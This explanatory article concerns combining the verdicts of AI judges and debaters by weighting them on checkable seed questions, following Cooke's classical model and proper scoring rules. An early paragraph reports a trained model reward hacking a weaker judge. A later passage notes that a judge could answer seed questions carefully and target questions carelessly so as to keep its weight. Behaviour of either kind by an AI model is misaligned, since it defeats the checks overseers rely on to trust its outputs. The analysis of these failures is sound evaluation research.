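# Weighting AI judges and debaters by their calibration on checkable questions

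## AI judges, debate and the problem of combining verdicts

An AI judge is a language model used to rate an answer, choose between answers or decide a debate. Developers use AI judges to compare models, to grade more output than people have time to read, and to supply the reward when they train new models. Often several judges rule on the same question, and someone has to combine their verdicts and decide how much each should count. Risk analysts have faced this problem with human experts since the 1970s. One of their methods was to ask every expert questions with known answers, score the replies, and give the better scorers more weight on the questions that mattered. Researchers have recently tried this method on language models.

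### What the judges are for

People usually use AI judges because there are too many outputs for people to score. In a typical case, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten models on 300 patient records and gave each diagnosis four scores. That took more than 10,000 evaluations, far more than a panel of doctors could do. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1) instead scored every output without knowing which model had produced it, and the paper used the unweighted mean of their scores. The AI jury agreed fairly well with 300 scores from human panels, though it was consistently stricter.

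A judge's mistakes do more harm when its ratings are used to train a model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge rates the model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. The model therefore also learns to exploit any mistakes the judge makes in its favour, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems against a smaller, fixed judge. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. They deliberately chose a weaker judge because a laboratory training its next model may have only older models and people to supervise it.

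Even a strong judge can be biased. One model in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers only swapped the order of the two answers. A panel of different models should reduce the effect of such biases, and Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that several smaller models from different families did better than one large judge at less than a seventh of the cost. The older argument for panels is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each judge is right 80% of the time and the judges err independently, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of nine about 98%. But language models are unlikely to err independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that nine of them provided about as much information as two independent voters.

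### What a debate is for

Debate is a proposed way to supervise models on questions that the judge could not decide alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests that two AI agents take turns making short statements, and that a human then decide which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's errors. The hope is that a judge who would not have found the flaw in a long argument can still recognise it once an opponent points it out.

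This hope has a formal version. A judge with limited (polynomial) time who assesses answers directly can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions come with a proof short enough for the judge to check. If the same judge watches a debate in which both sides play perfectly, it can handle problems in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class. PSPACE includes working out who wins from a given position in many board games. Irving and his co-authors also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When two debating agents chose the pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

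Real judges have benefited less evenly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing a single AI adviser argue for one answer, an arrangement called consultancy, did nothing for them. Among AI judges with no implanted beliefs, GPT-5.2 went from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 slipped from 85% to 79%, a fall just short of statistical significance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a partial explanation from five pairings of models. In their experiments a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge actually checked what the critic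 claimed. (They also warn that "debate" has a second meaning in the literature, where several models discuss a problem and then vote, with no judge at all.)

A judge's verdict after a debate may be wrong, so it matters a lot whether the judge's stated confidence reflects how likely the verdict is to be right. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debate can stay useful even where it cannot verify some answers, provided that judges avoid being confidently wrong in ways a debater could exploit.

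### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of questions a judge gets right, while calibration concerns the probabilities the judge attaches to its verdicts. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) defines a forecaster as calibrated if the event happens in $100p$ percent of the cases to which the forecaster gives probability $p$.

Suppose two judges each decide 1,000 questions and get 800 right, but one states 80% confidence every time and the other states 99%. The first judge is calibrated because its stated confidence matches the share of its verdicts that were correct. The second should have been wrong about ten times at 99% confidence, but it was wrong 200 times. Anyone acting on a single verdict would want to know which judge gave it, because people usually don't double-check a verdict stated at 99% confidence as they would one stated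 at 80%.

AI judges tend towards the second type. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge compared 490 pairs of answers and stated the probability that answer A was better. When its stated probabilities averaged 88%, A had won 76% of the time; when they averaged 69%, A had won only 46% of the time. Probabilities read from the model's internal word predictions were even less accurate. A won 31% of the cases that these put at about 3%.

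A judge can be well calibrated without being useful. If half of all claims in a field are true, a judge that answers "50%" to every claim is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone tell the true claims from the false ones. A good score must also reward confidence when it is justified.

### Scoring a stated probability

Two scores do this and recur throughout the literature. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It is a penalty, so lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the answer that proved true. It is never above zero, and higher is better. (Papers often reverse the sign of its average and call the result the negative log-likelihood.) Here are the two judges from above, with a third who tosses a coin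 and admits it:

| Judge | Accuracy | Mean Brier score | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 80% | 80% | 0.160 | −0.500 |
| Always states 99% | 80% | 0.196 | −0.929 |
| Tosses a coin, states 50% | 50% | 0.250 | −0.693 |

Both scores rank the calibrated judge first, but only the log score ranks the overconfident judge below the coin-tosser, because each wrong verdict at 99% scores $\ln 0.01$, about −4.6. A judge who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can raise the average. Dimitriadis and his co-authors show this happening to a real set of solar-flare forecasts from the Korean Space Weather Agency, and they quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought such a harsh judgement unacceptable. Analysts who use the log score often set a minimum probability to prevent infinite penalties.

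What the Brier and log scores share is that they are strictly proper: a judge's expected score is best when it reports the probability it really holds, and only then. For the Brier score the algebra takes a line. If the judge believes the probability is $q$ and states $p$, its expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The judge cannot change the last term, and the first is zero only at $p = q$. The expected log score, $q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)$, also peaks only at $p = q$. By contrast, if a judge's score were simply the probability it gave to the true answer, a judge who believes 80% would do best by stating 100%. Plain accuracy is proper, because exaggerating doesn't raise the expected score, but it is not strictly proper, because exaggerating doesn't lower the score either. It therefore cannot distinguish between the first two judges in the table.

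Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a scoring method that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". I. J. Good's work on the log score followed in 1952. Forecasting platforms still use both scores, Brier's at Good Judgment Open and the log score at Metaculus.

### From several verdicts to one

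The simplest way to combine verdicts is a majority vote, which throws the probabilities away. The linear pool keeps them. It is a weighted average,

$$P = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_np_n,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability from judge $i$ and the weights $w_i$ add up to one. Under equal weighting every judge gets $1/n$. Under performance weighting the weights come from each judge's record.

The method of combining verdicts can reverse the result. Suppose three judges put the probability that an answer is correct at 60%, 60% and 5%. A majority vote accepts the answer, but the equally weighted average is about 42%, below the 50% needed to accept it, because one confident dissenter outweighs two lukewarm supporters. Whether the dissenter should have that much influence depends on its track record. If it has often been confidently wrong, an analyst might set the weights at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10,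 which raises the average to 54.5% and reverses the rejection.

Some panels weight each vote by the confidence the judge reports at the time. Carro and her co-authors tried this with groups of human judges who had read a debate, and the groups reached 65.3% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for an unweighted vote. The method is easy to use because it needs no track record, but it gives the most weight to whichever judge claims the most certainty, who in the example above is the dissenter.

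To find out which judges deserve more weight, the analyst needs seed questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the judges do not. Target questions are the ones the analyst wants the judges to answer. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes that used both. Nine specialists answered thirteen seed questions about the region in 2006, such as the weight of fish landed commercially, before the official figures came out. The 41 target questions asked what the same figures would be in 2025, and also what they would have been if the St. Lawrence Seaway had never opened to ocean shipping.

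### Where seed questions came from

The method comes from engineering risk studies. According to Colson and Cooke, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardise expert judgement in 1975, but found wide disagreements between experts and had no established way to resolve them. In 1988 Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, and two colleagues proposed scoring experts against data. Cooke presented his full method, the "classical model", in 1991. It weights experts by their calibration and by how informative their answers are, and gives no weight to experts who score below a cut-off.

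In the interview *Building on Foundations*, Cooke credits Christian Preyssl with getting applications of the classical model started at ESTEC, the European Space Agency's technical centre. Nuclear safety work in Europe and the United States took up much of the 1990s and produced a standard manual, Cooke and Goossens (1999), *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*. Scientists also used the model to advise the authorities on Montserrat, where a volcano began erupting in 1995. Aspinall (2013), in *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*, counts sixteen years of these exercises. The World Health Organization used the model to estimate the global burden of food-borne disease, according to TU Delft's *Examples of SEJ studies using Cooke's Method*. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated, under Cooke's protocol, how much the ice sheets of Greenland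 and Antarctica will add to sea level. Colson and Cooke count 45 applications up to 2006 and another 33 by March 2015.

### What the evidence has to settle

This long history of use is weak evidence that the weights improve the answers, let alone that they would do so for language models. Three questions matter here: whether weighting helps on questions that weren't used to set the weights, whether someone can game it, and whether a record on checkable questions predicts performance on questions that nobody can check.

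A judge can do well on the seed questions by luck, so a weighted panel needs an out-of-sample test, which scores it only on questions that were not used to set the weights. If ten judges guess at random on ten yes-or-no seed questions, there is a 43% chance that at least one of them gets eight or more right. Performance weighting would reward that judge, even though its expected accuracy on the next ten questions would still be 50%. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), which brought Cooke-style weighting to language models, set the weights on 20% of the questions in each subject and tested on the other 80%, over five random splits. Such tests use up labelled examples, and more elaborate combining rules need more labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) divides a budget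 of human labels between ranking the judges, fitting the combining rule and choosing among the candidate panels, and holds back a further set for the final test.

Judges could still game the weighting, because a strictly proper score removes only the incentive to shade a probability to improve the expected score on a given question. A judge that could tell seed questions from target questions might answer the seed questions carefully and the target questions however it liked, without lowering its weight.

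Carry-over, the assumption that performance on the seed questions predicts performance on the targets, is the hardest of the three to test. Hanea and Nane (2021) list it among the method's main assumptions in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. In the Great Lakes study, it can't be tested directly because no one will ever observe the fishery in a world without the seaway. The same difficulty arises with AI judges because they are meant for questions whose answers can't be checked. Kenton and his colleagues worked on mathematics because they could check the answers, and they point out that anyone who had such labels for the real task would train on them directly and would not need a judge.

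## How seed questions are turned into weights

In the classical model, an expert answers each seed question with three numbers. If the question is how many tonnes of fish a lake will yield next year, the expert gives three figures that they think the yield has a 5%, a 50% and a 95% chance of falling below. These numbers, the 5%, 50% (median) and 95% quantiles, divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, then in the long run 5% of the true values will fall in each outer bin and 45% in each middle bin. Once the true values are known, the analyst counts how many fell in each bin and turns the counts into a weight.

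### The statistical accuracy score

Let $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$ be the probabilities the four bins should have, and let $s$ be the shares of the $N$ true values that actually landed in them. The relative information

$$I(s;p) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

measures the gap between the two. It is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly and grows as they diverge. (An empty bin adds nothing to the sum.) The same gap is stronger evidence on 100 seeds than on ten, so the analyst multiplies it by $2N$.

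If the expert is calibrated and the seeds are independent, $2N \cdot I(s;p)$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's statistical accuracy is the p-value under this distribution, the probability that a calibrated expert would show a gap at least as large by chance. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the counts fit the stated probabilities better.

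Most experts score badly. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* covers 49 studies from 2006 onwards, in which only 140 of 530 experts scored above 0.05. The best and worst scores in a single study usually differed by a factor of 10,000 or more. The usual fault is overconfidence. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) found that the true values for 6,761 forecasts from the same studies bunched at the extreme ends of the experts' ranges.

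### The information score

An expert can keep the true values out of the outer bins by stating enormous intervals, which are of little use to anyone. The information score rewards narrow ones. For each question the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. The analyst then spreads the probability of each of the expert's bins evenly over that bin and compares the result with a flat distribution over the whole range:

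$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k},$$

where $r_k$ is the share of the range that bin $k$ covers. The expert's information score is the average over all the seeds.

Suppose the range is 100 units wide and the expert's median sits in the middle. A 90% interval 60 units wide has an information score of 0.23, one 30 units wide scores 0.79, and one 15 units wide scores 1.40, so each halving adds about 0.6. The true value affects the score only through the range, and any expert can raise the score by narrowing the intervals. Doing so is discouraged because more true values then land in the outer bins. The score also depends on how widely the rest of the panel spread their answers, so it makes no sense to compare information scores between studies.

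### From two scores to one weight

An expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy times information, or zero if accuracy falls below the cut-off $\alpha$. Here are two experts who have each answered ten seed questions:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bins | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Statistic $2N \cdot I(s;p)$ | 2.1 | 15.0 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.55 | 0.002 |
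| Information | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy × information | 0.275 | 0.003 |
| Share of the weight without a cut-off | 99% | 1% |

For A the statistic is $20 \times 2 \times 0.5\ln(0.5/0.45)$, and for B it is $20 \times [\,2 \times 0.3\ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 \times 0.2\ln(0.2/0.45)\,]$. B's intervals are roughly a third as wide as A's, but six of the ten true values fell outside them when only one should have. B would need an information score above 150 to match A's weight. With a calibration cut-off of 0.05, B's weight would be zero.

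Cooke designed the product of the accuracy and information scores so that information matters only between experts whose accuracy is similar. Accuracy scores range over many orders of magnitude, while information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of a few. In a teaching example from TU Delft, one expert scores 0.608 for accuracy and 0.558 for information, and another scores 0.327 and 1.354. Their accuracy is similar enough that the second expert's higher information score earns them 57% of the pair's combined weight. A third expert has the highest information score, 1.418, but gets almost no weight because their accuracy score is 0.00004.

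The analyst can compute the information score in two ways. Global weights use the average over all the seeds, so each expert has the same weight for every question. Item weights use the information score for each question, so an expert who gives a wide interval on one question loses influence on that question only. Item weights are attractive if experts know which questions they know less about, but Nane and Cooke warn that they don't always.

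### Choosing the cut-off

The theory behind the model requires a positive cut-off but does not fix its value. In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke credits the decision analyst Simon French with the solution now in general use. For each possible cut-off, the analyst drops the experts who fall below it, averages the remaining experts' distributions using their weights, and scores the result on the seed questions as if the panel were one more expert. The analyst then uses the cut-off that gives the panel the highest product of accuracy and information.

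The optimised cut-off often leaves very few experts. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* gives the scores for eleven fisheries specialists who assessed what an invasion of Asian carp would do to Lake Erie. The panel was strong, with nine of the eleven scoring above 0.05 for accuracy, but the cut-off gave all the weight to Expert 4, whose accuracy was 0.76. Expert 9 had a higher product of accuracy and information (0.680 against 0.651) but an accuracy of only 0.53. Because the cut-off applies only to accuracy, keeping Expert 9 meant also keeping everyone more accurate, and any such mixture scored lower than Expert 4 alone.

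A single expert also received all the weight in 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*. Defenders of the model reply that the experts who received no weight are not worthless, because a smaller group already captures what they would add. Willy Aspinall, who has run many of these panels, prefers to set the cut-off low enough for every expert to keep some weight. Cooke concedes that this has worked well in practice, although it doesn't fit the theory.

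Nane and Cooke compared the options on their 49 studies. The table gives the median results across the studies for each kind of panel, including the percentage by which its median forecasts missed the true values.

| Weighting | Statistical accuracy | Information | Error of the median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.29 | 0.49 | 84% |
| Global, no cut-off | 0.39 | 0.71 | 65% |
| Global, optimised cut-off | 0.55 | 1.00 | 74% |
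| Item, no cut-off | 0.49 | 0.94 | 55% |
| Item, optimised cut-off | 0.64 | 1.09 | 60% |

These figures overstate how well performance weighting works, because the same seeds were used to set the weights and to test them. The overstatement is greatest for the optimised cut-off, which is chosen to maximise accuracy times information on those seeds. The procedure didn't optimise the measure in the last column, and on that measure the cut-off made both kinds of panel slightly worse.

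### Yes-or-no verdicts

An AI judge usually states the probability that an answer is correct, which gives the analyst no quantiles to work with. Cooke's method has a version for this case. According to Cooke and Goossens, the expert sorts events into bins labelled with probabilities, typically 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. The analyst then compares each label with the share of that bin's events that happened, using the same kind of test. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ events, its label is $p_b$ and a share $s_b$ of its events happened, the statistic is

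$$2\sum_b n_b\left[s_b\ln\frac{s_b}{p_b} + (1-s_b)\ln\frac{1-s_b}{1-p_b}\right],$$

with one degree of freedom for each bin. The analyst can measure information against a background of 50–50. A verdict at 95% then scores 0.49 and a verdict at 55% scores 0.005. A judge that always answers "50%" scores zero and so gets no weight.

Cooke and Goossens think the quantile format has distinct advantages. All 45 of their panels and the 49 later studies used it, so the classical model's long record comes from a kind of answer that AI judges rarely give. The version for yes-or-no verdicts also needs far more seed questions, because ten questions spread over nine bins leave about one in each. That would be too many for most human panels, but a language model can answer thousands in an afternoon.

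### Adding up scores or comparing frequencies

A simpler scheme would give every verdict a Brier or log score and base the weights on the average scores. The decision theorist Robert Winkler argued in the 1960s for evaluating experts with scores of this kind. Cooke has opposed using them for weights since 1991. In his standard example, an expert gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads. Each toss earns the same score whichever way it lands, so the total after 100 tosses is the same for 100 heads as for 50. A test of frequencies distinguishes the two cases, giving a p-value of 1 for 50 heads and about $5 \times 10^{-32}$ for 100 heads.

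The usual reply is that added scores are for comparing forecasters with each other. Ziegel, in *Proper scoring rules*, describes the standard procedure, which is to average a proper score over the same events for both forecasters and prefer the one with the better average. If the coin lands heads 100 times, a rival who said 90% each time has a mean log score of −0.105, much better than the −0.693 of the expert who said 50%. The total cannot show whether a lone forecaster is calibrated. But weighting a panel means comparing its members, so the coin example is a weaker objection to using added scores for weights than it seems.

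Cooke's other example is harder to dismiss because it does compare two forecasters. Each predicts rain on 1,000 days and uses each of ten probabilities 100 times. In the version that Nane and Cooke give, the numbers of days on which it rained are:

| Stated chance of rain | 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 |
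| Forecaster 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

Forecaster 1 is perfectly calibrated and Forecaster 2 is very poorly calibrated, yet Forecaster 2 has the better mean Brier score (0.09 against 0.17) and the better mean log score (−0.32 against −0.50). The two are equally informative in Cooke's sense because they use the same probabilities equally often, so their weights in the classical model would depend only on calibration. Forecaster 1 gets a p-value of 1. Forecaster 2's test statistic is 526, giving a p-value of about $10^{-106}$, so Forecaster 1 would get all the weight.

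Nane and Cooke correctly conclude that such scores let a forecaster's sharpness make up for poor calibration. But most people deciding whether to carry an umbrella would rather listen to Forecaster 2, whose forecasts separate wet days from dry ones almost perfectly. Anyone with the seed record can see that this forecaster's "45%" means 1% and correct it with a lookup table, yet the classical model discards the more knowledgeable forecaster because of this error. Nobody could build that table reliably from human experts' answers to ten seeds, but doing so is routine for an AI judge with thousands of seeds. The case for added scores therefore seems stronger for AI judges than it was for the panels Cooke had in mind.

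Nane and Cooke raise a similar complaint about a score that penalises an interval for its width and for missing the truth. For a quantity equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the correct central 90% interval has an expected penalty of 0.95, while an expert who absurdly claims a 40% chance that the value is exactly 0.5 has an expected penalty of only 0.83. But this compares a 90% interval with a 40% one. An honest 40% interval, from 0.3 to 0.7, has an expected penalty of 0.70 and beats the absurd claim. The example is a good reason not to mix scores for different tasks, but not a reason to avoid adding up scores when every judge has done the same task.

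The analyst needs a further rule, such as a softmax, to turn an average log score into a weight. The p-value can serve directly as a weight, but its size depends heavily on the number of seeds.

### Too few seeds and too many

Most human panels answer about ten seed questions, which is enough to expose only gross faults. In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) simulated a perfectly calibrated expert and a severely overconfident one, whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert got the higher accuracy score 24% of the time with five seeds and 14% with ten. Cooke's rule of thumb is that 20 seeds are enough to tell these two apart. Even 50 are not enough to tell the calibrated expert from a mildly overconfident one, whose intervals contain it 80% of the time.

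The weights can also change sharply when a single seed is removed. In a study of how pollutants disperse in air, two of the eight experts held all the weight, 77% and 23%. When Cooke left out each of the 23 seeds in turn and recalculated the weights, the leading expert's share ranged from 41% to 100%.

The chi-square approximation is poor on so few seeds. Nane and Cooke propose an alternative test that uses the exact position of each true value within the expert's distribution and has an exact formula for any number of seeds. However, this test ignores the direction of an expert's errors, so an expert whose medians are always a little too high scores the same as one whose medians are too high half the time and too low the other half.

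With AI judges the trouble comes from the opposite direction. No real judge is perfectly calibrated, and with enough seeds the test will detect any imperfection, however trivial. Suppose one judge's outer bins catch 11% of the true values and another's catch 12%, where both should catch 10%. Hardly anyone would care about the difference. Their statistical accuracy scores would be:

| Number of seeds | Judge with 11% in the outer bins | Judge with 12% in the outer bins | Ratio |
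|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.000000004 | 3.3 million |

If the two judges were equally informative, they would share the weight almost equally on 100 seed questions, but one would get all of it on 10,000, even though neither judge has changed. A conventional cut-off of 0.05 would exclude both.

The classical model's users have a remedy, which they devised for cases where experts answered different numbers of seeds. The analyst puts the smallest of those numbers into the formula for every expert and leaves the shares $s$ unchanged. One of the carp specialists answered only 11 of the 15 seeds, so the analysts scored everyone as if they had answered 11, which raised Expert 4's accuracy from 0.66 to 0.76. The standard software, Excalibur, has a setting called calibration power that lowers $N$ by multiplying it by a chosen fraction.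 An analyst with 10,000 seeds could set it to 0.01 and get the scores in the first row of the table.

That makes the scores usable, but depending on the fraction chosen, the same 10,000 answers can justify nearly equal weights or giving all the weight to one panel member. Cooke and Goossens discourage using the fraction to steer results in their procedures guide, and until recently nobody had offered a statistical reason for choosing one value over another.

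### Seeds that share a cause

Calleo (2026) gives such a reason in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. The chi-square test assumes that the seeds are independent, and real seeds often are not. In one of the panels that Cooke and Goossens describe, five property specialists forecast office rents for four Dutch cities in each of four quarters. That makes 16 seeds, but a slow year for the Dutch property market would lower all 16 rents. Only four of the rents came in above the median of the equally weighted panel. A result that low would happen about 4% of the time if the seeds were independent and the panel calibrated, but it would be much less surprising if the rents moved together.

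All the experts in a panel face the same true values, so a value that surprises one expert tends to surprise the others. Nane and Cooke measured this in a study of the polar ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds. They recorded where each true value fell in each expert's distribution and found that the question explained 55% of the variation and the expert less than 2%. When several seeds share a cause, one event that nobody foresaw can produce surprises on many of them and make calibrated experts look badly calibrated.

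Calleo's remedy is to work out how many independent seeds the actual seeds are worth. The design effect $d$ is the factor by which dependence inflates the random variation in the bin shares, averaged over the ways in which those shares can vary. The effective number of seeds is $N/d$. Suppose that the positions of any two true values within an expert's distributions have a correlation of at least $\rho$. Then for Cooke's four bins

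$$d \ge 1 + 0.271\,(N-1)\,\rho, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{N}{d} < \frac{1}{0.271\,\rho} \approx \frac{3.7}{\rho}.$$

The right-hand side does not contain $N$, so with a minimum correlation of 0.25, any number of seeds is worth at most about 15 independent ones. For AI judges, thousands of questions from one benchmark may rest on the same few textbooks or the same faulty answer key. If that created a correlation of even 0.05 between every pair, 10,000 seeds in this format would be worth fewer than 74 independent ones.

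Calleo simulated panels of six experts to see how much dependence between seed questions distorts the classical calibration test. When the seeds were independent, the test rejected between 3% and 6% of calibrated experts at a nominal 5% level. With strongly dependent seeds it rejected up to 68%. At one fixed strength of dependence, adding seeds raised the rate from 10% with ten seeds to 26% with 30 and 62% with 100, because the formula treated each new seed as independent evidence though it mostly repeated earlier ones.

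The simplest correction replaces $N$ with $N/d$ in the classical formula, which is exactly what the calibration power setting does. The setting should therefore be $1/d$, which an analyst can estimate from data. This only partly solves the problem for a large set of AI seeds, because if the seeds are independent, $1/d$ is 1 and the p-value again penalizes trivial faults.

Estimating $d$ is also difficult. If all the true values are higher than an expert expected, the expert may be biased or the seeds may share a cause, and a single set of true values cannot fully separate these explanations. Calleo's estimates for three real panels show how uncertain the results can be. In a study of political violence, the 21 seeds were equivalent to about 11 independent ones under the main assumptions, but to between 8 and 15 under other reasonable ones. All 15 experts in that study had accuracy scores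 below 0.001, and the panel was still judged poorly calibrated after the correction. In a study of oil and economic growth, where 20 seeds were also equivalent to about 11, the classical method had given one expert all the weight. The correction gave another expert 16.5% of it, but this change disappeared under a different assumption about which seeds were related.

Calleo recalculated 45 studies to see how much published results might depend on this, using assumed design effects because most studies do not record enough about their seeds to estimate them. A design effect of 1.25 moved more than 5% of the weight in 29% of the studies. A design effect of 2 did so in 44%, and it changed which expert had the most weight in 9%. The share of experts scoring below 0.05 fell from 75% to 53%. The weights moved less than the scores because the correction seldom changes which expert ranks first, and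 the optimised cut-off gives that expert most of the weight.

Correcting the accuracy score did not improve forecasts. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts, set their weights using 20 seed questions and tested them on 40 new ones. The corrected weights did about as well as the classical ones or slightly worse, apparently because the experts whom the classical score penalised too heavily mostly deserved low weights. The cut-off made a much larger difference. Without one, both kinds of weighting had forecast penalties 14% to 19% lower than equal weighting. With the optimised cut-off, which left most panels with only one or two effective members, the results ranged from 6% better than equal weighting to 1% worse.

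## What the records of professional expert panels show

Calleo could test the weights on 40 new questions because a computer had generated both the experts and the answers. Analysts of real panels can rarely run such a test, because they consult experts about quantities that nobody can measure in time for the decision. The answers have since become known for a few studies, but for most they never will. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* points out that scientific panels lack the thousands of participants and years of results that forecasting tournaments have.

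Researchers therefore rely on cross-validation. They use some of the seeds (the training set) to set the weights and score the weighted panel on the rest (the test set). With ten seeds there are 45 ways to train on eight and test on two, and a researcher can average the panel's scores over all of them.

Tests of performance weighting mean little if they use the same seed questions that set the weights. In such tests, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 76 of 78 studies, according to Hemming, Hanea and colleagues in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes the first 45 of those comparisons for reusing the training seeds and for judging success by the formula that had produced the weights. Cross-validation fixes the first problem, but nearly all the later tests still used that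 formula, the product of accuracy and information, which researchers call the combined score.

### Leaving out one seed at a time

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, was the first to ask how the classical model performs out of sample. Clemen removed each seed in turn, recalculated the weights from the others, and used them to predict the missing seed. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur by chance 21% of the time. Clemen compared equal weighting to an index fund that stock-market experts seem never to beat.

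Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then ran the same kind of test on more of the Delft studies. In 2008 they covered 28 studies and found that performance weighting did significantly better. Lin and Cheng (2009) covered 40 studies in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* and no longer found a significant difference. They doubted whether seed questions are worth the effort of writing them.

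Their figures are in some doubt. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) compares the scores in their 2008 paper with the published ones, both calculated with all the seed questions included. For a groundwater study, they gave performance weighting a combined score of 0.95, but the published score was 2.11. For a study of space debris, they gave 0.000006 instead of 0.25. Cooke could not identify the studies that six of their entries referred to. He also checked half of Clemen's results and confirmed the numbers.

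Cooke also objects to the leave-one-out method itself. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate the problem with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. Each expert's weight is proportional to the probability that their forecasts gave to the results so far. After five heads and five tails the weights are equal, and the pool gives heads 50%. If the tester leaves out one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the pool's probability of heads becomes

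$$\tfrac{4}{5}\times 0.8+\tfrac{1}{5}\times 0.2=0.68.$$

The tester now scores this pool on the omitted tail, to which the pool gives a probability of only 32%. Leaving out a head shifts the weights the other way, and the pool then gives that head only 32%. When all ten tosses set the weights, the weighted and equally weighted pools are identical. But when each toss is left out in turn, the weighted pool's likelihood over all ten is $(0.32/0.5)^{10}$, or about 1%, of the equally weighted pool's. Leaving out a seed removes the evidence against the experts who got it wrong, so they gain weight just before the pool is scored on that seed.

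This is a real weakness, but the example exaggerates it, because five heads and five tails is the result on which leave-one-out does worst. Averaged over every possible run of ten tosses of a fair coin, the leave-one-out log score is −0.835 per toss, exactly what weights set on nine tosses would score on average on a fresh tenth toss. Equal weights would score −0.693, and they really are better here, because the coin is fair and any preference for one expert is a response to luck. Leave-one-out gets this right on average, though it can badly mislead about a single run. The argument doesn't carry over exactly to the classical model, whose accuracy score is calculated from a whole set of seeds together rather than summed over them. Cooke's objection may therefore explain some of the weaker results, but the coin example doesn't show how much.

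### Larger tests with separate seeds

Cooke's own test in 2008 split the seeds in half. In each of 13 studies with at least 16 seeds, Cooke weighted the experts by their performance on one half, tested the weighted panel on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Performance weighting had the higher combined score in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke puts the probability of getting this result by luck at 0.0012, but that calculation treats the two comparisons from each study as independent. Performance weighting won both comparisons in nine studies, lost both in two and split the other two. Nine wins out of eleven would happen by luck about 3% of the time. One of the nine was a study of soil in which both pools had accuracy scores of 0.001 or less, so performance weighting did poorly there even though it won.

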